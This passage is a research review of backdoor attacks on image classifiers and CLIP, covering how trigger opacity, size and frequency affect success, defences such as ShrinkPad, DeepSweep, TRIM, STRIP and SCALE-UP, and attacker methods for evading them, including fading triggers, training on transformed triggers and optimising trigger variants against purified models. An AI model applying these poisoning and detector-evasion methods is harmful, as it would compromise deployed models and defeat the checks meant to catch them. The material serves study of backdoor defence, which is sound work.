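WaNet, one of the seven attacks, uses a smooth warping of the image as its trigger instead of a visible patch or picture. The warping shifts parts of the image slightly, and the attacker can strengthen it by increasing the shifts. On CelebA, the attack on a model trained at the weakest setting, 0.4, succeeded 96% of the time at that strength and 99% at 0.6. The rate dropped to 44% at 1.0, recovered to 85% at 1.6 and fell again to 64% at 2.0. Lin and colleagues attribute these swings to periodic factors in the warping and report that the overall trend is still upward. If WaNet fails at one increased strength, it may therefore still succeed at a higher one.

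Compression triggers are a different exception because the limit is on planting the backdoor, not on its response to a stronger trigger. The attacker saves an image at a chosen JPEG quality, and lower quality makes the trigger stronger. On MNIST and GTSRB, the attack planted a working backdoor only at the lower qualities. Lin and colleagues suggest that mild compression changes the small, simple images in these datasets too little for a model to learn the difference.

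### Mixing strengths during training

An attacker can make a backdoor less sensitive to fading by including the trigger at two strengths in the training data. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, half with a square patch at an opacity of 0.1 and half with a more opaque patch. They tested each model at ten trigger opacities from 0.1 to 1.0 and recorded the attack's lowest and average success rates.

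| Training opacities | Lowest success rate | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single opacity | 10.6% | 84.7% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.8% | 99.1% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 67.0% | 92.8% |

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues report 92.77% for a mix of 1.0 and 0.1, but in their detailed results that figure is for a mix of 0.7 and 0.1. The mix of 1.0 and 0.1 still raises the lowest rate from about 10% to 67%, so the error affects only the size of the improvement.

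The success at an opacity of 0.1 is surprising because a patch that faint did not plant a backdoor by itself. A model trained only at 0.1 had success rates of 12% to 16% at all ten opacities. The stronger patch apparently helped the network learn a pattern that it could detect in the fainter one. A patch at 0.2 was not strong enough to do this, and the success rate stayed at or below about 40% when 0.2 and 0.1 were mixed.

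Mixing trigger sizes during training had a similar effect. A model trained only with a patch 10 pixels wide had a success rate of 11% when the patch was 2 pixels wide. A model trained with patches 3 and 10 pixels wide had a rate of 81% on the same test. Variety in the training triggers also helped in Li and colleagues' experiments with flipped and shrunk images.

### Stickers, plastic sheets and glasses

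Lin and colleagues also photographed physical triggers and tested the photos on models trained with digital triggers. For patches, they used stickers of several sizes at several distances. For blended triggers, they placed translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities in front of the scene. In the examples they show, the attack succeeded when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the digital one, and failed when it was smaller or fainter.

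These examples agree with the digital grids, but they are weak evidence because Lin and colleagues give no success rates for them. They report only that physical attacks generally succeeded less often than digital ones. Besides changing the sticker's size in the picture, a change in distance can also blur the sticker and move it.

Chen and colleagues had earlier tested real sunglasses and reading glasses on five people. Adding faint digital glasses to the training photographs was not enough, so they also included 20 real photographs of the other four people wearing the glasses. The training data therefore contained both faint and full-strength triggers. With 20 digital and 20 real poisoned images, the sunglasses reached a success rate of 100% for two of the five people. For the others, the rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. Each rate comes from only five photographs of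 one person, so one photograph changes it by 20 percentage points.

### Why stronger triggers tend to work

The stamping formula may explain the imbalance. A filter in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values. If the filter lies entirely on the trigger, its sum changes linearly from the photograph's value to the trigger's value as opacity rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose a filter outputs about 0 on ordinary photographs and 10 on the fully opaque trigger. It then outputs 3 when the trigger's opacity is 0.3. A network trained with the opaque trigger can distinguish 10 from 0 by responding to any value above 5, so it would miss the trigger at 0.3. A network trained at 0.3 needs a threshold below 3, which every more opaque trigger also exceeds.

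A threshold halfway between clean and triggered images would also fit the square patch, whose success rate passes 50% at about half the training opacity. The cartoon would need a threshold closer to the training trigger. Real networks combine many filters over many layers, so this is only a rough model. A single threshold can't explain why EfficientNet responded less to the opaque patch than to a faint one.

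Lin and colleagues used an existing method to find the neurons most affected by the backdoor in two models, one trained with the trigger at an opacity of 0.4 and the other at 1.0. They then compared these neurons' activations on clean images and on images with the trigger at opacities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. As the trigger's opacity increased, the activations rose and the triggered images became easier to tell apart from the clean ones. The separation was weaker in the model trained at 1.0, which is consistent with its poor response to faint triggers.

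Lin and colleagues found the same relationship after replacing the network's usual activation function, ReLU, with a sigmoid. ReLU outputs can grow without limit, while sigmoid outputs level off, so the pattern does not depend on unlimited growth. However, they did not raise or lower the activations directly to see whether the output changed, so the measurements do not prove that these neurons cause the imbalance.

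They also made a two-dimensional map of the signals entering the final layer. Images with a fully opaque trigger formed a tighter cluster than images with a trigger at 0.5 opacity. They give the model's training opacity as 0.5 in one place and 1.0 in another, so it is hard to tell whether the map shows a strengthened trigger or a faded one.

Lin and colleagues describe the failure of weaker triggers as overfitting to the stronger trigger used in training. However, the threshold model does not require the network to have memorised that exact trigger. If it had, triggers stronger than the training one should also fail, and they usually don't.

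### Coarse and fine detail

Opacity and size describe how much a trigger changes an image, but equally large changes can have different effects. Rao, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Rethinking CNN’s Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, compared changes to coarse and fine detail using the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a weighted sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves describe large areas of light and shade, and narrow, high-frequency waves describe edges and texture.

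Rao and colleagues used random noise as the trigger and added it to either the low or the high frequencies of the poisoned images. In the high frequencies, a noise strength of 0.06 was enough for a high success rate. In the low frequencies, the attack needed a strength of 0.8 and still succeeded less often. They argue that low frequencies carry most of the information about the object in a photograph, so the classifier learns from the clean training images to associate these frequencies strongly with the correct label.

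The comparison may overstate the difference, because the high-frequency noise could have changed the image more. In another experiment, they set the boundary between low and high frequencies at one third of the range. On a 32×32 image, the high-frequency region then contains nearly four times as many wave patterns as the low-frequency region. At equal strength, high-frequency noise would therefore change the image about twice as much in total, well short of the thirteenfold difference in required strength.

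Rao and colleagues also split ordinary triggers by frequency. Most of the change made by a BadNets patch is in the low frequencies, but the high-frequency part alone still had a 99.8% success rate on CIFAR-10. The middle and high frequencies of WaNet's warping could plant a working backdoor, but its low frequencies could not.

These appear to be matched tests, with the same trigger in training and testing, so they show which triggers a network can learn, not how it responds to a changed one. The two questions are related for some kinds of change. Lowering a trigger's opacity weakens every frequency component of the change it makes to the image by the same proportion. Resizing or blurring the trigger alters the balance between those components, which gives a network another possible reason to stop responding.

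The higher sensitivity to fine detail does not easily explain the results for blended triggers. Random noise contains a lot of fine detail, but Chen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found that it needed a higher training opacity than the cartoon. The cartoon has sharp outlines and large areas of uniform colour, so it may have changed the images more at the same opacity. Neither group matched the two pictures for how much they changed the images in total, or separated their frequencies. Rao and colleagues suggest training with an invisible trigger and testing with a physical one that has the same mix of frequencies, but they did not try this.

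## Defences that alter the image before or during classification

If a backdoor stops working when its trigger moves or shrinks, a defender can block it by shifting or shrinking every image before classifying it. A defender can also use the changes that a backdoor tolerates to detect it. If a classifier keeps giving the same answer as an image becomes unrecognisable, the image may contain a trigger. Some backdoors are open to both defences because they tolerate one change, such as extra brightness, but fail when the trigger moves a few pixels.

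### Flipping and ShrinkPad

Li and colleagues based two defences on their finding that backdoors are sensitive to position. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so both defences alter the whole image. Flipping mirrors the image from left to right, so a trigger in the bottom right corner moves to the bottom left. ShrinkPad shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. With ShrinkPad-4, a 32×32 image becomes 28×28 and can go in 25 positions. Neither defence requires clean images or access to the model's weights, and both take almost no time.

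The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19. The faded patch has an opacity of 0.2, and the label-consistent attack is Turner and colleagues' method of poisoning images without changing their labels.

| Attack | No defence | Flipping | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, solid patch | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Faded patch | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
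| Label-consistent | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |

On the BadNets model, flipping reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 91.0%, and ShrinkPad-4 reduced it to 87.6%. On ResNet-34, success rates were similar under flipping and ShrinkPad-4 but lower under ShrinkPad-2, at 15% to 24%. ShrinkPad-4 also reduced accuracy slightly less on that network.

ShrinkPad changes a trigger's size as well as its position, and both changes seem to matter. If all 25 placements are equally likely, ShrinkPad-4 returns the solid patch to its original corner 4% of the time. The attack's measured success rate was 1.6%, so the patch must often have failed even in that corner, probably because it had shrunk from 3 pixels to about 2.6.

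Alterations that leave the trigger in place were much less effective. On ResNet-34, Li and colleagues added enough random noise to reduce clean accuracy from 94% to 36%, and the solid-patch attack still succeeded every time. Random changes to hue, contrast, brightness or saturation left all three attacks with success rates above 92%.

### Why flipping failed against the label-consistent attack

Li and colleagues say that flipping the image fails against the label-consistent attack because the attack's trigger is symmetric. Turner and colleagues had placed a pattern in all four corners and mirrored it from one side to the other, so flipping swaps the left and right patterns and leaves the whole trigger unchanged.

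The stamping formula makes this explanation precise. Let M stand for mirroring, x for the photograph and t for the trigger. Mirroring only rearranges pixels, so

M[(1 − α) · x + α · t] = (1 − M[α]) · M[x] + M[α] · M[t]

For a symmetrical trigger, M[α] = α and M[t] = t. Mirroring the triggered image therefore gives (1 − α) · M[x] + α · t, which is the mirrored photograph with the original trigger on it. Mirroring doesn't change what the photograph shows, so the success rate should barely change. It rose by 0.1 percentage points on both networks.

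Other results rule out two alternative explanations. Faintness alone doesn't protect a trigger from flipping. The label-consistent trigger was faint, with an opacity of 0.25, but the success rate of the faded patch fell to 0.9%. The label-consistent backdoor also depends on where its trigger appears. ShrinkPad-4, which moves the patterns away from their corners, reduced the success rate to 3.7%.

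The attack's use of all four corners may also explain why ShrinkPad-2 was less effective against it than against BadNets. Four of ShrinkPad-2's nine possible placements leave one of the patterns in a corner of the image, whereas only one placement keeps a single patch in its corner.

Turner and colleagues compared one-corner and four-corner triggers, with "frog" as the target class. The two performed similarly when training used no random flips or crops. With flips and two-pixel crops, the one-corner trigger became almost useless and the four-corner trigger improved. This supports the explanation, but the flips and crops were applied together, and to the training images rather than the test images. A more direct test would be to plant a label-consistent backdoor with a one-corner trigger and then flip the test images, which neither group reports doing.

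### DeepSweep

Flipping and ShrinkPad did much worse on a wider range of triggers. *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested them on eight attacks, which had an average success rate of 95.4% without a defence. Flipping reduced the average to 41.7% and ShrinkPad-4 to 50.2%.

Both defences cut the success rates of the four attacks with small square triggers to at most 13%. However, an attack that spread a watermark across CIFAR-10 images still succeeded 88% of the time after flipping and 100% after ShrinkPad-4.

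They also failed against a small computed pattern in the bottom right corner. The attack still had success rates of 97.5% and 98.5%, even though flipping moved the pattern to the other side of the image. Qiu and colleagues had chosen the attack's target class by giving the pattern to a clean network and taking its output. The pattern may therefore have resembled the target class before any poisoning, which could make it less dependent on position.

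Flipping can also reduce accuracy on clean images when left and right carry meaning. On German traffic signs, it lowered accuracy from 96% to 53.5%, presumably because a mirrored "turn right" sign looks like "turn left".

Qiu and colleagues' own defence, DeepSweep, changes both the images and the model. They started with 71 ways of altering an image and selected six that weakened the triggers and kept clean accuracy above 70%. The defender applies these six to 10,000 clean images and trains the backdoored model on the altered images for five more epochs (passes through the data). At test time, the defender applies two median filters to each image and randomly shifts, rotates and rescales it. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which can erase small details.

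DeepSweep reduced the average attack success rate to 5.3% and average clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. Qiu and colleagues measured each rate on only 200 images, so small differences between defences mean little.

DeepSweep also reports results for each stage alone on three of the attacks. Applying all six alterations to the test images without retraining left success rates of 14% to 42% and reduced clean accuracy to between 40% and 65%. Retraining alone left success rates of 0% to 39%. Using both stages left success rates of 1% to 18% and clean accuracy of at least 81%. Much of DeepSweep's advantage over flipping and ShrinkPad therefore comes from retraining the model.

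### Training on transformed triggers

An attacker can counter flipping and ShrinkPad by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training, as Li and colleagues did. The network can't fit these images by responding to the trigger in only one corner at one size, so it learns to respond to the trigger even after a defender flips or shrinks the image.

The solid patch kept its 100% success rate under flipping, ShrinkPad-2 and ShrinkPad-4. The faded patch stayed at or above 98.7%. Under ShrinkPad-4, the label-consistent attack's success rate rose from 3.7% to 90.9% on VGG-19 and from 4.8% to 98.7% on ResNet-34.

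ShrinkPad leaves black borders. If only the poisoned images had them, the borders could have become a trigger and produced these results. Li and colleagues therefore transformed the clean training images in the same way, so that borders would not predict the target class.

Li and colleagues shrank the training images by up to four pixels, and success rates still dropped sharply when the defender shrank test images by more than that. A defender could shrink images further, but this would probably reduce clean accuracy further, and an attacker could train on a wider range. The attacker may then need more poisoned images. The label-consistent attack used fewer than the others, and on VGG-19 its success rate without a defence fell from 95.6% to 86.0% when its triggers varied.

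### Removing the trigger from the image

Training on transformed triggers defeats defences that move the trigger, but not necessarily those that remove it. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a defence that removes the trigger and needs only the classifier's predictions.

TRIM uses a general-purpose segmentation model to divide the image into regions. It ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because these probably show the main object or the background. It then paints over each remaining region in turn to match its surroundings, and classifies each altered image. If the predicted class changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it paints over all the suspicious regions in the original image and classifies the image again. To save time, it stores descriptions of regions it has already checked and reuses the earlier result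 when a similar region appears.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared TRIM with ShrinkPad on five attacks. The averages were:

| Dataset and defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 97.9% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad | 8.8% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TRIM | 3.8% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-10, none | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet-10, ShrinkPad | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet-10, TRIM | 5.1% | 76.8% |

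The gap was largest for the label-consistent attack on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where the success rate was 78% with ShrinkPad and 2% with TRIM. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ShrinkPad, because its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 42% to 86% across attacks, whereas Li and colleagues measured about 88% to 91%.

TRIM assumes that the trigger occupies a fairly small region that the segmentation model can separate from the rest of the picture. The main comparison used 3×3 triggers, so the attack listed as "Blended" was probably a faded patch. Its low success rate under TRIM, about 6%, is therefore little evidence that TRIM can remove a cartoon mixed into the whole image. Triggers that differ from picture to picture were harder to remove, and attacks using them still succeeded 16.3% of the time. TRIM can also be slow, because the more realistic of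 its two repainting methods takes almost six seconds to repaint a single region of a large photograph.

A fainter trigger can also cause problems for this kind of defence. Lin and colleagues tested Februus, an earlier method that tries to remove triggers from images, on a model trained with a fully opaque flower as the trigger. When they reduced the flower's opacity to about 0.5, the attack success rate and accuracy on the cleaned images were both about 50%.

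### Detectors that look for stable predictions

STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo alter an image to check whether it contains a trigger. In STRIP, the defender lays clean pictures over the image and checks how much the prediction changes. The prediction should change for an ordinary photograph, because it becomes hard to recognise, but should stay on the target class if the image contains a trigger. This assumes that the trigger still works underneath another picture, and Qiu and colleagues point out that STRIP may fail if the clean picture overlaps the trigger. STRIP also requires the model's predicted probabilities, while SCALE-UP and TeCo use only the predicted class.

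*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on Li and colleagues' finding that a brighter trigger works as well as the original. Since a defender can't brighten a trigger without knowing where it is, SCALE-UP brightens the whole image. It makes five copies by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, with white as the upper limit, and classifies each copy. The image's score is the share of copies that receive the same class as the original, and the defender rejects images that score above a chosen threshold.

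This test assumes that brightening an image destroys the photograph's content before it destroys the trigger. That is plausible for an opaque black-and-white patch, because multiplying pixel values leaves black at 0, and white stays at the maximum of 255. Guo and colleagues found that a backdoored network stayed confident about triggered images as they became brighter, whereas its confidence in clean images fell. A clean network lost confidence in both kinds of image, so the stability came from the backdoor and not just from how the stamped images looked.

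TeCo applies several common corruptions, such as noise, blur and compression, and records how severe each must be to change the predicted class. It flags an image when these severities differ widely, on the assumption that a clean image withstands the different corruptions about equally well and a trigger withstands some much better than others. Li and colleagues showed that a trigger's tolerance can be very uneven, since their patch survived heavy noise but not a small shift, though TeCo's corruptions do not include shifts.

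Researchers usually measure such detectors by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of triggered images caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that the detector gives a random triggered image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Guo and colleagues compared several detectors on CIFAR-10, including ShrinkPad, which presumably flags an image when the prediction changes. The middle column of the table is for a backdoor trained on transformed triggers.

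| Detector | BadNets | Transformed triggers | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| STRIP | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Training on transformed triggers made ShrinkPad much less useful but barely affected STRIP and SCALE-UP. This is expected, because STRIP and SCALE-UP both assume that predictions for triggered images stay stable when the image is altered, and a backdoor that tolerates more changes gives more stable predictions. STRIP did no better than guessing on WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Guo and colleagues attribute such failures to the assumption that the trigger is the same pattern in every image.

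### Fading a trigger to avoid detection

STRIP and SCALE-UP become less reliable when the attacker uses a weaker trigger at test time. Lin and colleagues trained a model with a fully opaque square patch and then faded it to an opacity of 0.7. The attack's success rate fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%, but SCALE-UP's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 and STRIP's from 0.99 to 0.80.

The failed attacks can't explain most of SCALE-UP's decline. Even if the 8% of triggered images on which the attack failed had been indistinguishable from clean ones, the AUC would have fallen only to about 0.92. Many triggered images must therefore have been classified as the target class when Lin and colleagues tested them unaltered, but not after SCALE-UP brightened them.

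Other weakened triggers also had high success rates and mediocre detection scores. A cartoon trigger trained at an opacity of 0.3 and tested at 0.25 had a success rate of 95%, with an AUC of 0.84 for both detectors. A flower patch shrunk from 10 pixels to 8 had a success rate of 86%, with an AUC of 0.73 for SCALE-UP and 0.64 for STRIP.

For STRIP, this is probably because laying another picture over the image weakens the trigger further. A faded trigger can lose less opacity than a full-strength one before it stops working.

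The reason is less clear for SCALE-UP and may depend on the trigger's colours. Suppose a black trigger pixel covers a light pixel of value 200. At full opacity, the result is 0 and stays 0 however much SCALE-UP brightens it. At an opacity of 0.7, the result is 60, which turns white when multiplied by five. Brightening can therefore erase the dark parts of a faded trigger. This can't explain a lower AUC for a trigger with no dark parts, such as a white patch, because brightening would return it to pure white. Lin and colleagues did not test either cause.

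An attacker can also try to avoid detection by changing how the model is trained. Guo and colleagues trained a network to give brightened triggered images their correct classes, which reduced SCALE-UP's AUC to 0.47. However, small amounts of random noise that barely affected an ordinary backdoor sharply reduced this one's success rate, so a defender could block it by adding noise to every image. Fading the trigger at test time avoids this problem because the model stays the same, though the faded trigger might also be easier to block with a second alteration.

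### The backdoor remains in the weights

Flipping, ShrinkPad, TRIM and the three detectors leave the model's weights unchanged. ShrinkPad-4 lowered the attack success rate on Li and colleagues' VGG-19 from 100% to 1.6%, but the network still responds to the original trigger every time if it is used without the defence. Guo and colleagues warn that SCALE-UP can filter out triggered images but does not make the model less vulnerable.

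DeepSweep is the exception because it retrains the model. But most of its published attack success rates are for altered test images, so they don't show how much of the backdoor the retraining removed. Retraining alone removed very little from one face recognition network, where a square trigger still had a 100% success rate when Qiu and colleagues left the test images unaltered.

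## Purified models tested with changed triggers

Unlike ShrinkPad and STRIP, purification changes a backdoored model's weights, so the defender doesn't have to alter or check every image. Researchers usually test a purified model by measuring the attack success rate with the original trigger. A low rate shows that the model no longer responds to that trigger, but it may still respond to a variant.

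### How purification works

The defender usually has the model's weights and a small set of clean images, often about 5% the size of the training set, but doesn't know the trigger. The simplest approach is fine-tuning, or training the model a little longer on clean images with correct labels. None of these images contains the trigger, so a network can fit them without losing the backdoor. Newer methods therefore change the network more forcefully. FT-SAM trains the network so that its error stays low even when its weights shift slightly, which should suppress the weights the backdoor depends on. FST resets the final layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a class. This breaks the layer's existing link to the target class.

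Pruning removes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, describe the ideal guide for this, the trigger-activated change of each neuron:

trigger-activated change = average of (activation with the trigger − activation without it)

The defender can't calculate which neurons matter to the backdoor without the trigger, so has to estimate. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. ANP removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to adversarial noise, meaning small disturbances chosen to cause errors.

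Distillation trains one network to imitate another. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images to create a teacher. The defender then trains the backdoored model to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in an image the intermediate layers respond most strongly. This suppresses responses that the teacher lacks, so it weakens the backdoor only to the extent that fine-tuning has already weakened it in the teacher.

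Unlearning trains the model to give triggered images their correct labels. A defender who knew the trigger could train on it directly, which Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) call exact purification in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. In practice, the defender has to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse does this by looking for a small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to one class, and BTI is a more recent reconstruction method. The purifiers i-BAU and SAU instead generate small image changes that cause the current model to make mistakes, and train it to resist them.

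These differences could affect how a purified model responds to variants of the trigger. Unlearning one pattern directly suppresses the response to that pattern, while removing a neuron should weaken every variant that relies on it. Unlearning also fails if the reconstruction fails. Lin and colleagues found that FeatureRE, another reconstruction method, detected backdoors trained with a square patch at opacities up to 0.5. At opacities of 0.6 and above, its average score was in the range for clean models, even though the attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

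The same purifier can give very different results even with the original trigger. Iwahana and colleagues used a sunflower patch for their BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after FST. Min and colleagues used a 3×3 checkerboard, and FST reduced the success rate to 0.8%. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reports a rate of 1.5% after FST in its BadNets experiment. The triggers may explain the difference, but the training settings differed too.

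### Few tests with plain variants

Few published studies seem to have tested purified models with moved, resized, faded or strengthened triggers. Lin and colleagues, who varied trigger strength most systematically, left retraining, pruning and distillation for future work. Qiu and colleagues came close with DeepSweep, in which they retrained each model and then shifted, rotated and rescaled its test images. But they chose those changes to weaken the trigger, whereas an attacker would look for changes that make it more effective.

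Min and colleagues tested purified models with a strengthened trigger, although they don't discuss this as a test of variants. They planted one backdoor by blending random noise into CIFAR-10 images at an opacity of 0.1, then tested every model with the noise at 0.2. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the success rate was 100% before purification and between 0% and 5.8% after purification with ANP, i-BAU, FT-SAM, FST or BTI. With 10% poisoned, the rates after purification were between 0.1% and 5.2%. A clean model had a rate of 0.9%.

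Doubling the opacity was therefore not enough to reactivate this backdoor. The result covers only one kind of trigger at one test opacity, with no attack success rate at the original opacity for comparison. It may also overstate how well ANP works, because Min and colleagues tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the one that best combined a low attack success rate with high clean accuracy.

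Lin and colleagues tested a related defence, RAB, at several trigger strengths. RAB is a robust training method, not a purification method, because it starts from the poisoned training data instead of a finished model. It makes many copies of the data with random noise added, trains a network on each copy and combines the networks' predictions. This guarantees that a trigger that alters the image by less than a certain amount can't change the prediction.

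Lin and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of two poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. RAB reduced the attack's success rate by 80% at every test opacity when the square patch had an opacity of 0.3 in training. When the training opacity was 0.5, strong test triggers still succeeded more than 98% of the time. RAB also lowered clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

A fully opaque test patch changes an image equally in both cases, so the size of the test trigger can't explain the difference. The added noise may have hidden the fainter patch during training and kept the networks from learning it properly, while the patch at 0.5 stayed visible enough to learn. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their result shows that a defence can work against a trigger trained at one strength and fail against one trained at another, but it provides little evidence about models that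 a defender purifies after training.

### Searching for a variant that works

Most evidence on how purified models respond to changed triggers comes from trigger variants found by optimisation. Zhu and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models with seven attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training images. They applied six purifiers to each backdoor, giving 42 combinations, and searched for a small change to the trigger that would make each purified model output the target class.

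The search produced one pattern of changes for all images, which the attacker adds to a picture along with the original trigger. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 steps. These changes are hard to see, but even for a patch trigger they can extend beyond the patch and cover the whole image. If all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image change by the full 0.05, the changes add up to about 51, whereas a solid 3×3 patch can add at most 9.

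The table shows attack success rates with the original trigger and then with the optimised variant, when the attacker knows the purified model's weights. An asterisk marks combinations where Neural Cleanse removed nothing, so the success rate was the same as before purification.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | NAD | i-BAU | FT-SAM | SAU | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2% → 97% | 2% → 95% | 4% → 97% | 2% → 95% | 1% → 93% | 1% → 98% |
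| Blended | 100% → 100%* | 48% → 100% | 27% → 100% | 12% → 100% | 5% → 98% | 0% → 100% |
| Input-Aware | 1% → 92% | 1% → 94% | 0% → 22% | 1% → 96% | 1% → 85% | 0% → 91% |
| LF | 99% → 99%* | 75% → 99% | 12% → 99% | 6% → 97% | 2% → 91% | 5% → 98% |
| SSBA | 97% → 100%* | 71% → 100% | 3% → 91% | 4% → 93% | 2% → 90% | 1% → 94% |
| Trojan | 3% → 95% | 6% → 96% | 1% → 90% | 4% → 96% | 1% → 88% | 9% → 97% |
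| WaNet | 99% → 100%* | 1% → 96% | 1% → 95% | 1% → 95% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 98% |

Input-Aware and SSBA use a different trigger for each image, LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern, and Trojan uses a pattern computed from a network. The optimised variants raised the average success rate by 76.94 percentage points, from 17% to 94%. The four marked combinations already had success rates too high to rise much, and without them the average increase is about 85 points. NAD had also left much of the backdoor in place for three attacks, so those results are weak evidence about backdoors that seemed to be gone.

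Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who could see only the model's predicted scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The average success rate was then 60%, an increase of 43 points. In six combinations, the variant did worse than the original trigger. The largest drop was for LF after NAD, from 75% to 17%.

In a third test, the attacker had no access to the purified model and searched for trigger changes using other purified versions of the same backdoored model. This test also limited the overall size of the change rather than the maximum change per pixel. Average success rates were between 70% and 99.5% for five of the purifiers. The seven rates published for FT-SAM are identical to the white-box rates for i-BAU in the table above, which suggests a copying error. Since all the purified versions started from the same weights, a change that works on one may work on another even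 if no backdoor remains.

This third test also produced a variant that succeeded 99.8% of the time against Input-Aware after i-BAU, although the search with full access had reached only 22% on the same model. A single failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no working variant.

Random noise did not reliably block the variants found through queries. When Zhu and colleagues added noise of up to 0.02 to each image, the attack still succeeded 71% to 88% of the time across four purifiers, and clean accuracy was 86% to 90%. Noise of up to 0.05 reduced the success rate to between 57% and 75%, but clean accuracy fell to about 70% or less.

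They extended the search to CLIP, which is trained on pairs of images and captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs and purified the model in two ways. After ordinary fine-tuning, the original triggers still succeeded 57% of the time on average, and optimised variants raised this to 92%. After CleanCLIP, a purifier designed for such models, the original triggers still succeeded 27% of the time and the optimised variants 80%.

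### The same search on clean models

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make many classifiers misclassify it, whether or not they have a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran the search on clean models. The table compares the average success rates of optimised variants on clean and purified models.

| Dataset and network | Weights known, clean | Weights known, purified | Queries only, clean | Queries only, purified |
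|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the search succeeded 94% of the time on purified models and 85% of the time on models that had never had a backdoor. Most of the success on purified models therefore doesn't require a residual backdoor. Purified models were still about nine points more vulnerable, but success rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

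The difference between purified and clean models is even smaller when attackers can only query the model. Without the four combinations in which Neural Cleanse removed nothing, the average for purified models falls from 60% to about 56%, roughly the same as for clean models. On this dataset, the query-based results give almost no evidence that backdoors remained in models that a purifier had changed.

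Tiny ImageNet provides better evidence. When the attacker knew the model's weights, optimised trigger variants succeeded 71% of the time on purified models and 40% on clean ones. When the attacker could only query the model, the rates were 41% and 14%. An arbitrary search was much less likely to succeed on this dataset, perhaps because it has 200 classes, so the extra success on purified models is easier to see. Some of that extra success may come from purifiers that failed outright, since these averages cover all combinations of attack and purifier.

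The limit on the size of the changes also affects the comparison. Zhu and colleagues found that the success rate approached 100% for every purifier when they allowed larger changes, but high rates were difficult to reach with smaller ones. If the limit is too high, a search can succeed on any model and no longer distinguish purified models from clean ones. The comparison with clean models does not include CLIP, so the CLIP results are harder to interpret than those for Tiny ImageNet.

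### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor without a search, using their backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how closely a purified model's internal responses to the trigger resemble those of the original backdoored model.

They first find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger, using the trigger-activated change. They then show triggered images to the backdoored, purified and clean models and record the activations of those neurons. A standard measure called centred kernel alignment compares the activations of two models and gives 1 if both models relate the images to one another in the same way. For each layer, the coefficient is

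(S(purified, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)) / (1 − S(clean, backdoored))

where S is the similarity between two models. The final value is the average over all layers. By construction, the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0. If a purified model has a similarity of 0.8 in one layer and the clean model has 0.5, for example, the layer's score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

Many purified models had high coefficients even though the original trigger rarely worked on them. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the backdoors were still present but dormant. They also found that, for most attacks, purified models with higher coefficients were more vulnerable to optimised variants of the trigger. However, each of these correlations is based on only six purifiers.

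A high coefficient doesn't show that the remaining activity can still change the output. FST had a notably high coefficient, probably because it resets the final layer and leaves much of the earlier network intact. The earlier neurons may then respond to the trigger as before without affecting the new final layer's output. FT-SAM had a relatively low coefficient, yet optimised variants of the trigger succeeded about 96% of the time after either method.

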